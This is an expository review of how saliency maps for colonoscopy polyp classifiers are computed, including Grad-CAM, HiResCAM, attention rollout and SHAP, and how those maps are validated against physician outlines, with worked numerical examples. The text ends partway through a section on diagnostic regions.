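# Comparing saliency maps with physician annotations in colonoscopy AI

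## Polyp-recognition models and the question of where they look

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for colonoscopy analyse images of the inside of the large bowel to find polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining, or to identify their type. Some of these systems also produce a saliency map, which most papers call a heatmap. This is a coloured overlay meant to show how much each region of the image contributed to the output. Researchers commonly validate the maps by comparing them with regions that physicians have marked on the same images. It is hard to say how much a good match establishes about the model.

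### Polyps and colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a thin, flexible tube with a camera at its tip through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching the lining on a screen. Withdrawal takes about eight minutes. If a polyp appears, the endoscopist can usually remove it right away with tools that run through the same tube.

Most bowel cancers start as polyps. Finding and removing polyps could reduce cancer risk by up to 90%, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance from NICE, the institute that advises the health service in England. The risk varies greatly between polyps. Adenomas are precancerous. Sessile serrated lesions, which are flatter and harder to spot, can also turn into cancer, while hyperplastic polyps are generally considered benign. Risk also depends on size. A clinical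 expert told NICE's committee that fewer than one in a thousand polyps under 5 mm ever become cancerous.

Endoscopists miss up to 26% of adenomas and 27% of serrated polyps, mostly small or flat ones, according to figures cited in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). *Deep learning driven colorectal polyp analysis* (Divya and Sudha, 2026) lists fast camera movement, poor light, debris left in the bowel and tiredness among the causes. A missed polyp can keep growing, and some patients develop cancer after a colonoscopy that seemed to clear them. Endoscopists are therefore usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Hsu and colleagues cite a 3% fall in the risk of these later cancers for each percentage point increase in that rate.

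An endoscopist can find a polyp and still misjudge its type. Normally a laboratory examines the removed tissue under a microscope to identify it, but this costs money, and most tiny polyps turn out to be harmless or nearly so. Guidelines therefore allow two cheaper approaches. Under "resect-and-discard", the endoscopist removes a small, benign-looking polyp without sending it to the laboratory. Under "diagnose-and-leave", the endoscopist leaves in place a polyp smaller than 5 mm in the last stretch of the bowel if highly confident that it is not an adenoma. Both depend on judging the polyp correctly by eye. Mistaking an adenoma for a hyperplastic polyp may leave a precancerous growth in the patient, while the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary removal.

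### What the software does

Software can help with polyp detection, which is determining whether and where there is a polyp, and with characterisation, which is determining what kind it is. The clinical literature calls the first computer-aided detection (CADe) and the second computer-aided diagnosis (CADx).

Detection is much closer to routine use than characterisation. NICE's guidance, published in March 2026, lets hospitals use six detection systems for most patients for four years, provided the manufacturers gather evidence during that time. It confines characterisation to research. So far, detection software has mainly helped endoscopists find small adenomas. Hsu and colleagues compared colonoscopy with and without it in 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals whose endoscopists already had high detection rates. They found at least one adenoma in 58.5% of patients with the software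 and 53.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and most of the extra adenomas measured 5 mm or less. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review that informed NICE's decision, included 43 studies of detection but only nine of characterisation. The characterisation results were inconsistent, and no study of either kind had data on later cancers or deaths.

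Characterisation also requires more trust from the endoscopist than detection does. A false alarm from a detection system leads only to a second look, but a wrong verdict of "benign" means that an adenoma stays in place if the endoscopist acts on it under diagnose-and-leave. Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, name lack of trust as one likely reason why endoscopists seldom use such systems for tiny polyps. They attribute part of the distrust to the systems' "black box" character, meaning that the systems give a verdict without showing the grounds for it. Saliency maps are one attempt to show those grounds.

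### Labels, boxes and outlines

The form of a model's output largely determines whether people ask for a saliency map. A classifier returns a label and a score for an image, such as "premalignant, 0.93". A detector draws a box around each suspected polyp; the system in the Taiwanese trial showed a blue box on a second monitor and sounded an alert. A segmentation model labels each pixel as polyp or not polyp, which produces an outline.

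These forms do not correspond one-to-one to the two clinical tasks. A classifier can do part of detection by sorting pictures into "polyp" and "no polyp", or do characterisation by sorting them into "benign" and "premalignant".

The training data also differ. Divya and Sudha describe HyperKvasir, a large public collection from Norway, as holding 10,662 labelled images of the digestive tract, with boxes and hand-drawn outlines for 1,000 polyp images. A classifier trained on the labels alone receives one label per image and no information about which part of the image it refers to, so training rewards any image feature that helps predict the label.

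The question of where a model looked comes up mostly for classifiers, because a label and a score have no location. Two classifiers could give the same polyp the same label and score, one because of the pattern on the polyp's surface and the other because of something at the edge of the frame. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes explaining classifiers as the typical use of heatmaps. The question is less pressing when a model draws a box or an outline, which the endoscopist can check against the screen at once. It still applies to detectors, since a box shows the place but not the features that led to it, and the same researchers also computed maps for a model that detects breast lesions.

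### From a coloured map to a score

A saliency map is a grid of numbers the size of the image. A high number means that, according to the method, the region contributed a lot to the model's output. Software turns the numbers into colours, usually red for high and blue for low, and lays them over the image. Researchers usually compute the map after training, by applying a separate procedure to the finished model. In colonoscopy they most often use Grad-CAM, which works from signals inside the network. *Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on Visual Explanation in Digestive Endoscopy* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 34 articles that used visual explanations of this general kind, 13 of them on colonoscopy.

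Descriptions of saliency maps usually borrow from the language of human sight. *PolypVision* (2026), which presents a system for classifying and outlining polyps, is typical. It reports that the model "consistently focuses on the polyp lesion" when the classification was correct, and that the maps show "attention" scattered over the surrounding tissue when it was wrong. Thijssen and colleagues are more careful and put "looks" in quotation marks. The word is figurative, because a network has no gaze that could be recorded the way an eye tracker records an endoscopist's eyes moving from one spot to another. Every pixel of the image enters the calculation, whether the map later shows it in red or blue. But the final score can depend more strongly on some regions than on others, so "where did the model look?" has to mean something like "which parts of this picture would have changed the score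 if they had been different?"

Validation against physicians puts a number in place of the impression that a map looks sensible. The procedure has four steps, and the study by Thijssen and colleagues contains all of them:

1. Run the model. Four classifiers labelled 2,133 pictures, showing 376 polyps between them, as benign or premalignant.
2. Compute the map. The researchers made a Grad-CAM map for each prediction.
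3. Obtain a physician's marks. A research physician traced every polyp in an annotation program. The pixels inside such a tracing form the mask.
4. Score the match. The researchers calculated what percentage of the highlighted area lay on the polyp, and separately what percentage of the polyp the highlighted area left uncovered.

The fourth step needs two measures because a map can score well on one and badly on the other. If a polyp covers 10,000 pixels, a highlighted patch of 2,000 pixels wholly inside it scores 100% on the first measure but leaves 80% of the polyp uncovered. A patch of 20,000 pixels that covers the entire polyp leaves nothing uncovered but scores only 50% on the first measure. Other studies score the match differently.

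The physician's part in this is limited. In the third step the physician records where the polyp is, from the picture alone, and has no access to the model's workings. Nor does anyone, in any of the four steps, alter the picture or the model to find out whether the score really hung on the highlighted region. (Thijssen and colleagues did go on to test whether maps that sat on the polyp went together with correct diagnoses, which is a further question again.)

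### Agreement and faithfulness

A saliency map can be judged by its agreement, meaning how well it matches what the physician marked, or by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it shows what the model's output depended on.

Papers use different names for agreement and faithfulness. Lago and colleagues call agreement "plausibility" and measure it against labels that people supply. They call faithfulness "fidelity" and measure it against the mechanisms the model used to reach its output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, requires a faithful map to pick out all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A map can therefore fail by omitting one of these regions, even if every region it highlights mattered.

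Not everyone uses "plausibility" to mean a match with an outline. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* takes its definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg, who did much to separate plausibility from faithfulness. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces the person reading it, whether or not it is faithful. A map that covers the polyp will often be plausible in that sense too, but agreement, as the colonoscopy studies measure it, is narrower and easier to define because it only compares two regions of an image.

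Measuring agreement between a saliency map and a physician's annotation requires only the map and the annotation mask. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that two common scores measure this agreement but not whether the model's output depends on the marked region. One score checks whether the map's highest point lies inside the region, and the other adds up how much of the map lies inside it. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, such as blanking out the highlighted pixels and running the model again.

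Images with dye are a common case in which the two answers differ. Before cutting out a polyp, endoscopists often inject blue-tinted fluid under it, which lifts the polyp and makes its edge easier to see. HyperKvasir has one class for images of these dyed, lifted polyps and another for dyed resection margins. *A two-phase transfer learning framework for gastrointestinal diseases classification* explains that these margins help to determine the state of the site after removal.

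Suppose someone trains a polyp classifier on pictures in which nearly all the polyps sit on blue dye. Blue then predicts the label about as well as the polyp does, and the classifier's score may come to depend on it. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it works in the dataset even though the dye comes from the procedure and is not a sign of a polyp. If the score does depend on the dye, a saliency map that highlights the blue rim around a polyp accurately shows what the model uses. The map would still agree poorly with a physician's outline of the polyp, since most of the highlighted area falls outside it. Another saliency method might highlight the polyp itself in the same picture. That map would agree closely with the outline but misrepresent the model, and an endoscopist who saw only that map could not tell that it was wrong.

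In *endoExplain*, an audit of colonoscopy classifiers and their saliency maps, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) trained models on HyperKvasir to tell polyps from other pictures of the lower bowel. Of the 721 polyp pictures in their training set, 702 showed dyed, lifted polyps, as did 149 of the 155 in the test set. The classifier they selected recognised 98% of the dyed polyps in the test set but only two of the six ordinary ones. All 18 of its false alarms were pictures of dyed resection margins. Six ordinary polyps are too few for a reliable rate, and Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco say only that the pattern is consistent with the classifier relying on traces of the procedure. The dataset cannot establish which feature produced any single prediction.

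## How a saliency map is computed

Colonoscopy studies usually compute saliency maps with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier. These networks process an image in layers. In each layer, small filters slide over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to edges and corners, and those in late layers respond to larger structures such as parts of an object. The end of the network combines the feature maps into one score per class, for example "polyp" and "no polyp".

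### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM starts from the feature maps of one late layer, A₁, A₂ and so on, where Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of map k. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to the most complex patterns while its grids still follow the layout of the image. But the grids are coarse. In the VGG network they have 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a patch 16 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. Many later classifiers end in a 7 × 7 grid for the same picture. A small polyp may fit into one or two cells, and the map then cannot show whether the polyp's surface or its border raised the score. Each cell also responds to an area larger than its own patch, because every layer combines neighbouring values from the one before.

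The method also needs the gradient of the class score y with respect to each cell, which software computes by working backwards through the network. Here y is the score before softmax, the final operation that turns scores into probabilities. The gradient measures how steeply y would rise if the number in that cell increased slightly and everything else stayed the same. Because it describes only tiny changes around the cell's current value, it can be a poor guide to what would happen if the pattern disappeared from the image.

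Grad-CAM then averages the gradients of each feature map over its Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Each feature map now has a single weight for the whole image, even if its pattern raises the score in one place and lowers it in another. The method multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

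Removing the negative values hides evidence against the class, because a cell that lowered the score appears blue, just like a cell that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they kept the negative values, the error in locating objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. *GRALIS* (2026), which proposes another way of assigning credit to parts of an input, treats the step as a visualisation heuristic that no principle of attribution requires. Selvaraju and colleagues compared design choices by how well the maps located objects, so some of Grad-CAM's tendency to highlight objects may come from the method and not from the classifier.

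Next, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the surrounding values. This averaging gives a typical saliency map its smooth contours but adds no detail.

The last step rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, so that the software can assign colours. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) describes two common methods. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. The other, min-max rescaling, subtracts the minimum and then divides by the range. With either, the highest cell becomes 1. A map whose largest value was 0.001 gets the same red spot as a map whose largest value was 50, and only a map with the same value everywhere has no bright spot. Red therefore marks the highest value within one picture, and the colours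 of two pictures cannot show which one contained the stronger evidence.

Kim and colleagues also show that rescaling can change a map while the model stays the same. Their example uses CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which works on a grid of class scores. Suppose two cells have the values 1 and 3. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.33 and 1. Adding 10 to every cell of every class does not change the predicted probabilities, but the two cells become 11 and 13, which rescale to 0.85 and 1. The weaker cell moves from the cool end of the colour scale to the hot end. Min-max rescaling avoids this problem, but the resulting values are still meaningful only within their own map.

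### HiResCAM and a case where the peaks differ

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging step. A single weight can only scale a feature map or flip its sign as a whole. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then sums over the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

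Two feature maps with four cells each are enough to show the effect. The last two columns show the maps after removing negative values and before rescaling.

| Cell | A₁ | Gradient for A₁ | A₂ | Gradient for A₂ | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

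The pattern behind A₁ occurs only in the top left, where it raises the score. The gradients in the other three cells are negative, so the pattern would have lowered the score if it had occurred there. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients, which gives A₁ the weight (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. The top left cell comes to −0.5 × 4 = −2, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. A₂ gets the weight 1/4, so its bottom right cell comes to 0.5 and is the only red spot on the map after rescaling. The HiResCAM map peaks in the top left instead. If a physician had outlined a polyp there, checking whether each map's highest point fell inside the outline would give a miss for Grad-CAM and a hit for HiResCAM, although the model and the picture are the same.

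### Three further variants

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, deal with another consequence of averaging. Suppose three patterns belong to the object and cover 15, 4 and 2 of the 80 cells in their feature maps, with a gradient of 1 where they occur and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives them the weights 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller patterns fade from the picture. In a colonoscopy image, the same effect could suppress a small polyp next to a large one. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and gives each remaining one its own coefficient:

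wₖ = Σᵢⱼ cₖ(i, j) · max(0, ∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

Chattopadhyay and colleagues take Y to be the exponential of the class score, which makes the coefficients easy to compute. The coefficient for a cell is g²/(2g² + Sₖg³), where g is the gradient of the ordinary score y in that cell and Sₖ is the sum of all values in Aₖ. A large Sₖ makes the coefficient smaller, which reduces the weight of patterns that cover a wide area. In the two-by-two example, A₁ gets the weight 1/6 and A₂ the weight 1/4, apart from a common factor that rescaling removes. The map has the value 0.67 in the top left cell and 0.5 in the bottom right.

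XGrad-CAM, from 2020, keeps Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map but lets each gradient count in proportion to the activation in its cell:

αₖ = Σᵢⱼ (Aₖ(i, j)/Sₖ) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Gradients in cells where the pattern is absent therefore have no effect. In the example, both weights are 1 and the map is the same as HiResCAM's, but the two methods can produce different maps when a pattern occurs in several places with different gradients.

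*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) computes the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the combination of them that captures the most variation in activation, and displays its strength in each cell. In the example, this gives 4 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. The method uses neither gradients nor a class score, so the result would be the same if every gradient had the opposite sign.

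Muhammad and Yeasin regard this independence as an advantage, since the map can locate an object even when the classifier mislabels it. Eigen-CAM had the lowest error in locating objects on four of the five networks they tested. When they altered images just enough to change the predicted class, the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical. But a map that stays the same when the predicted class changes cannot explain why the classifier chose that class. In *CAManim* (2023), a paper on animating such maps, Eigen-CAM highlights the dog in a photograph when the target class is cat. If a polyp is the most conspicuous thing in a frame, Eigen-CAM will probably highlight it whether the classifier predicts "benign" or "premalignant". The map would then match the physician's outline regardless of what the classifier relied on.

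### When the peaks must coincide

Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM cannot disagree if the chosen layer feeds only average pooling and one linear layer. Average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean. The linear layer multiplies each mean by a weight wₖ and adds a constant b:

y = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

If the number in one cell of Aₖ rises slightly, y changes by wₖ/Z times that amount, wherever the cell is. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z in every cell of the map. Grad-CAM averages Z identical numbers and gets wₖ/Z. XGrad-CAM takes a weighted average of the same identical numbers and also gets wₖ/Z. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by wₖ/Z directly. All three arrive at

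Σₖ (wₖ/Z) · Aₖ(i, j)

and so have the same map and the same peak. The two-by-two example could not arise in such a network, because the gradients for A₁ differ between cells.

Draelos and Carin prove this for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, and show that both also match CAM once rescaling removes the constant factor. They name ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet as networks with this ending. Their proof does not include XGrad-CAM, but the same substitution works for it. Grad-CAM++ can still peak elsewhere because it ignores every feature map with a negative wₖ and adjusts the weights of the others by their total activation. Eigen-CAM can also peak elsewhere.

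Gradients generally vary between cells if another convolutional layer or a non-linear operation stands between the chosen layer and the pooling. They also vary if the network has no pooling and the final layer has a separate weight for each cell. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) points out that when gradients vary, Grad-CAM can violate the "dummy axiom", which requires that a part of the input with no influence on the output receives no credit. A cell with a gradient of zero still gets credit if the average gradient for its feature map is positive.

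### What the HiResCAM guarantee covers

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is faithful for convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer, meaning a linear layer that takes in every cell of every feature map. The proof requires the saliency map to come from the last convolutional layer. The class score is then b + Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j), and each weight is also the gradient for its cell. HiResCAM displays the products wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j), added up over k at each position. If the two-by-two example belonged to such a network and b were zero, the score would be 6, with 4 from the top left cell and 2 from the bottom right. Grad-CAM would show nothing in the top left cell, even though it supplied two thirds of the score.

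Grad-CAM shares the guarantee if average pooling comes before the fully connected layer, because it then produces the same map. Draelos and Carin state that neither method has a guarantee for any other convolutional network, including those with several fully connected layers, such as VGG.

The proof also applies to the cells of the last feature maps, not to the pixels of the image. Draelos and Carin consider it acceptable to enlarge the grid of cells to cover the image because typical networks preserve spatial relationships. This is a reasonable approximation, but dye at a polyp's edge can contribute to the value of a cell in the middle of the polyp. The proof therefore establishes how much each cell added to the score, but not which feature of the image produced the cell's value.

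Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on everyday photographs, using versions of ResNet and DenseNet without average pooling so that the maps could differ. Grad-CAM deviated from the true contributions for all 20 object types. HiResCAM's deviation was zero, as the proof guarantees. Crowdworkers who saw 250 pairs of maps side by side usually judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight bigger in 14%.

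Grad-CAM also matched human outlines of the objects slightly better than HiResCAM, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Mean IoU was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet version, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet version. Grad-CAM apparently scored higher, despite describing the model less accurately, because it spreads its highlight over more of the object. This spread can mislead in medical images. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which Grad-CAM places the evidence for a lung abnormality on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM places it in the lungs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

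### Attention maps from vision transformers

Some newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others in proportions called attention weights, which the network calculates separately for each image. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and the classifier computes the class scores from it.

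It is tempting to display the summary token's attention weights in the last layer as a saliency map. By then, however, every token already contains a mixture of several patches. The weights also leave out the residual connections, through which each token carries its previous content forward unchanged. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to take both into account. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) sets out the procedure, each layer of a transformer has several sets of attention weights, and rollout first averages them into one matrix Ā. It then mixes this half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for the content that each token keeps:

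Â = 0.5 · Ā + 0.5 · I

Multiplying these matrices together across all the layers gives an estimate of how much each patch contributed to the summary token. The estimates form a coarse grid, which software enlarges and colours in the same way as a Grad-CAM map.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* argues that rollout is closer to the transformer's own processing than gradient methods are, because attention weights are part of the calculation that produces the answer. But the rollout map does not depend on the class, so for a given image, a polyp classifier would give the same map for "benign" and "premalignant". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also cautions that the information flow rollout describes only approximates how the network's internal states evolve.

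### Perturbation methods and SHAP

Perturbation methods change the image and record how the score changes. The simplest is occlusion, which covers one square at a time and maps the drop in the score. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Their Grad-CAM maps looked very similar to the occlusion maps and took far less computation.

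Other methods combine both approaches. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) describes Score-CAM, which masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. Ablation-CAM replaces a feature map with zeros or averages and uses the change in the class score as the weight.

SHAP is the perturbation method with the most developed theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it to give each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout among players according to what each adds to the possible teams. For an image, the players are regions and the payout is the model's score.

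Suppose an image has two regions, a polyp and a patch of dye. The model's score is 0.1 with both regions absent, 0.3 with the polyp alone, 0.6 with the dye alone, and 0.9 with both. Adding the polyp raises the score by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.3 if it is added after the dye, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Adding the dye raises the score by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added after the polyp, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The two values sum to 0.8, the full difference between the score with neither region and the score with both. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) says that this complete division of the difference distinguishes Shapley values from other methods. In SHAP, the starting point is normally the model's average prediction.

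The number of combinations doubles with each additional region, and 20 regions give more than a million. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, therefore estimates the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the estimate assumes that features are independent and that the model is linear. Neighbouring parts of a colonoscopy image are not independent, because they show the same tissue under the same light.

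In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024) applied SHAP to a polyp classifier. A separate algorithm first groups similar pixels into regions, and the user decides how coarse the regions are. SHAP simulates removing a region by filling it with values from a background set of images, so the map depends on which images are in that set. The map shows regions that support the prediction in pink and regions that oppose it in blue. It keeps the negative evidence that Grad-CAM sets to zero, but readers used to Grad-CAM colours could easily misread the blue.

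### Choices a study has to report

A Grad-CAM map depends on which layer the user selects, so many different maps are possible for the same image, as Hicks and colleagues point out. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the earlier the layer, the less well the map located objects. A study therefore needs to identify the layer precisely enough for others to repeat the computation. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a transformer for eye images, specifies the "norm1" layer of the final block.

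In their audit of colonoscopy classifiers, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco identify the layer used to compute their saliency maps only as "the final convolutional block". Their Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM maps often peak in different places, which cannot happen if that layer feeds only average pooling and one linear layer. The standard EfficientNet-B0, which they used for their main results, ends this way, so the maps probably come from an earlier point in the network.

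The target class matters most when the model is wrong. If a classifier calls an adenoma benign, the map for "benign" shows what supported the error, and the map for "premalignant" shows what supported the correct answer. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco computed all their gradient-based maps for the polyp class. Selvaraju and colleagues used the predicted classes when they tested how well Grad-CAM locates objects.

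A study should also state whether it rescaled each image separately or put all images on a common scale, and how it handled maps without a clear maximum. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco rescaled each image separately. Among 6,000 maps, they found one, from HiResCAM, with the same value everywhere. When pixels tied for the highest value, they used the first one, which in a uniform map is the top left corner.

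The colours affect what a reader notices. Hicks and colleagues used the common "Jet" scale, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco argue that a translucent Jet overlay on a colour image makes weak or widespread activation hard to see, and they placed a different scale over a greyscale image.

To compare a map with an outline, researchers usually also need a threshold for which pixels count as highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum, so the size of the highlighted area varied with how the map's values were distributed. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco kept the top 20% of pixels, which gives the same area in every picture, however small the polyp is.

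The threshold can change how far apart two methods appear to be. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps with boxes around objects in everyday photographs. When they counted every pixel above zero, the average IoU was 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.34 for Grad-CAM++. When they set the threshold at half the maximum, the averages were 0.16 and 0.28.

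## What the physician marks

Colonoscopy researchers have asked physicians to outline a polyp or draw a box around it, mark the region that supports a diagnosis, view images while an eye tracker records their gaze, or judge a saliency map already on the screen. A saliency map can match one of these references but not another on the same image.

| Reference | What the physician does | Question it answers |
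|---|---|---|
| Outline or box | Draws around the polyp, or checks a line that someone else drew | Where is the polyp? |
| Diagnostic region | Marks the part of the image that supports a diagnosis | Where is the evidence for this diagnosis? |
| Eye movements | Views images or video with a task to do | Where did the eyes point during this task? |
| Verdict | Judges a finished saliency map | Does this map look acceptable? |

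### Outlines and boxes

Outlines and boxes are the easiest reference to obtain because public datasets already contain them. Kvasir-SEG, a widely used benchmark, and HyperKvasir each contain 1,000 polyp images with masks. The physician's role varies by dataset: experts drew the masks by hand for CVC-ClinicDB, which contains 612 images of 31 polyps, while in other datasets physicians mainly checked annotations made by non-physicians.

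PolypGen is one of these. Ali, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-centre polyp detection and segmentation dataset for generalisability assessment*, describe how they built it from the images of more than 300 patients at six hospitals. Three researchers divided the images between them and drew the outlines. Six senior gastroenterologists, all with over 20 years of experience in endoscopy, reviewed the results. The researchers followed written rules:

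- On a raised polyp, outline only the part that protrudes, and take care near the normal folds of the bowel.
- On a polyp with a stalk, include everything that is raised, except where it lies on a fold.
- On a dyed polyp, outline only the part without dye.
- Leave out anything that an instrument or stool covers, even if this splits the polyp into separate pieces.
- Zoom in on a flat polyp before drawing, and ask the hospital's expert if necessary.
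- Do not outline a polyp that is too far away to see clearly.

Annotation rules affect a saliency map's score. Under the PolypGen rules, a map that highlights the dyed part of a polyp is scored as highlighting an area outside the polyp. So is a map that correctly highlights a distant polyp, because that polyp has no mask.

SUN, a collection of colonoscopy video frames showing 100 polyps, uses boxes to mark the polyps. Carlini, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing accuracy and explainability in colorectal lesion classification with attention-supervised Vision Transformers* that three research assistants decided whether each frame showed a polyp and drew the boxes. Two endoscopists, each with experience of more than 5,000 colonoscopies, then checked the boxes and corrected them where necessary. A frame counted as showing a polyp if more than half of the polyp was visible.

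Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines but include some of the surrounding bowel. A round polyp that touches all four sides of its box fills 79% of it. A long polyp lying diagonally fills much less. For example, a strip 100 pixels long and 20 pixels wide, tilted by 45 degrees, fills 28% of its box. A saliency map could therefore lie entirely inside the box and barely touch the polyp.

### How far annotators disagree

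In the first round, the PolypGen reviewers rejected 676 of 2,213 outlines (30.5%) as clinically unacceptable. The researchers redrew a further batch of ambiguous cases after comments from the experts, and the second review rejected 34% of those. Competent people therefore often draw a line that an expert will not accept. PolypGen does not provide two independent outlines of the same polyp, so these rejection rates do not measure how far apart the lines were.

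*SAGE* (2026), a collection of endoscopy images from South Asia, gives some idea of how much physicians disagree. Three medical experts independently labelled the same 100 images, and their agreement on the number of polyps was 0.757 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is above the usual minimum of 0.667 for drawing tentative conclusions, but the experts still sometimes counted different numbers of polyps, and when physicians disagree on the count, their masks differ by at least one whole polyp.

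*IMA++* (2025) compares several people's outlines of the same lesions, though on skin rather than in the bowel. In the most extreme cases, 23 images, annotators drew outlines that did not overlap at all. The dataset also combines the outlines into a consensus mask, once by majority vote and once with STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates how reliable each annotator is. The two consensus masks had a mean Dice score (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) of 0.86, which for a single pair of masks corresponds to an IoU of 0.76. The reference mask therefore depends on the method used to combine the outlines as well as on the outlines themselves.

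A small difference in how two physicians draw outlines lowers the IoU of their masks far more for a small polyp than for a large one. Suppose both outline the same round polyp, and one draws the line 5 pixels further out. If the polyp has a radius of 100 pixels, the IoU is 100²/105², or 0.91. If the radius is 20 pixels, it is 20²/25², or 0.64.

This disagreement limits the average score that any saliency map can reach. A map that matches the first physician's mask of the small polyp has an IoU of 1 with that mask and 0.64 with the other, an average of 0.82. No other map can have a higher average. This is because 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so a map's distances to the two masks must add up to at least the distance between the masks. If two masks have an IoU of J, the average IoU of any map with the two is therefore at most (1 + J)/2.

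A study with only one mask per image cannot measure how much physicians disagree about a polyp's border. A map with an IoU of 0.7 might agree with the physician as well as a second physician would, or much less well. A small difference between two saliency methods might also reflect how generously one annotator draws. But disagreement about the border cannot explain very low scores. In Draelos and Carin's tests on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM maps had a mean IoU of about 0.3 with human outlines, far below any limit that a few pixels of disagreement would set. Border differences also matter less if a study measures only whether the map's highest point lies on the polyp, because they change the result only when that point is near the edge.

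### Diagnostic regions

An outline gives every part of the polyp equal weight, but endoscopists often base a diagnosis on a particular feature. They tell adenomas from harmless polyps by studying the surface pattern, and a small, clear patch may be enough.

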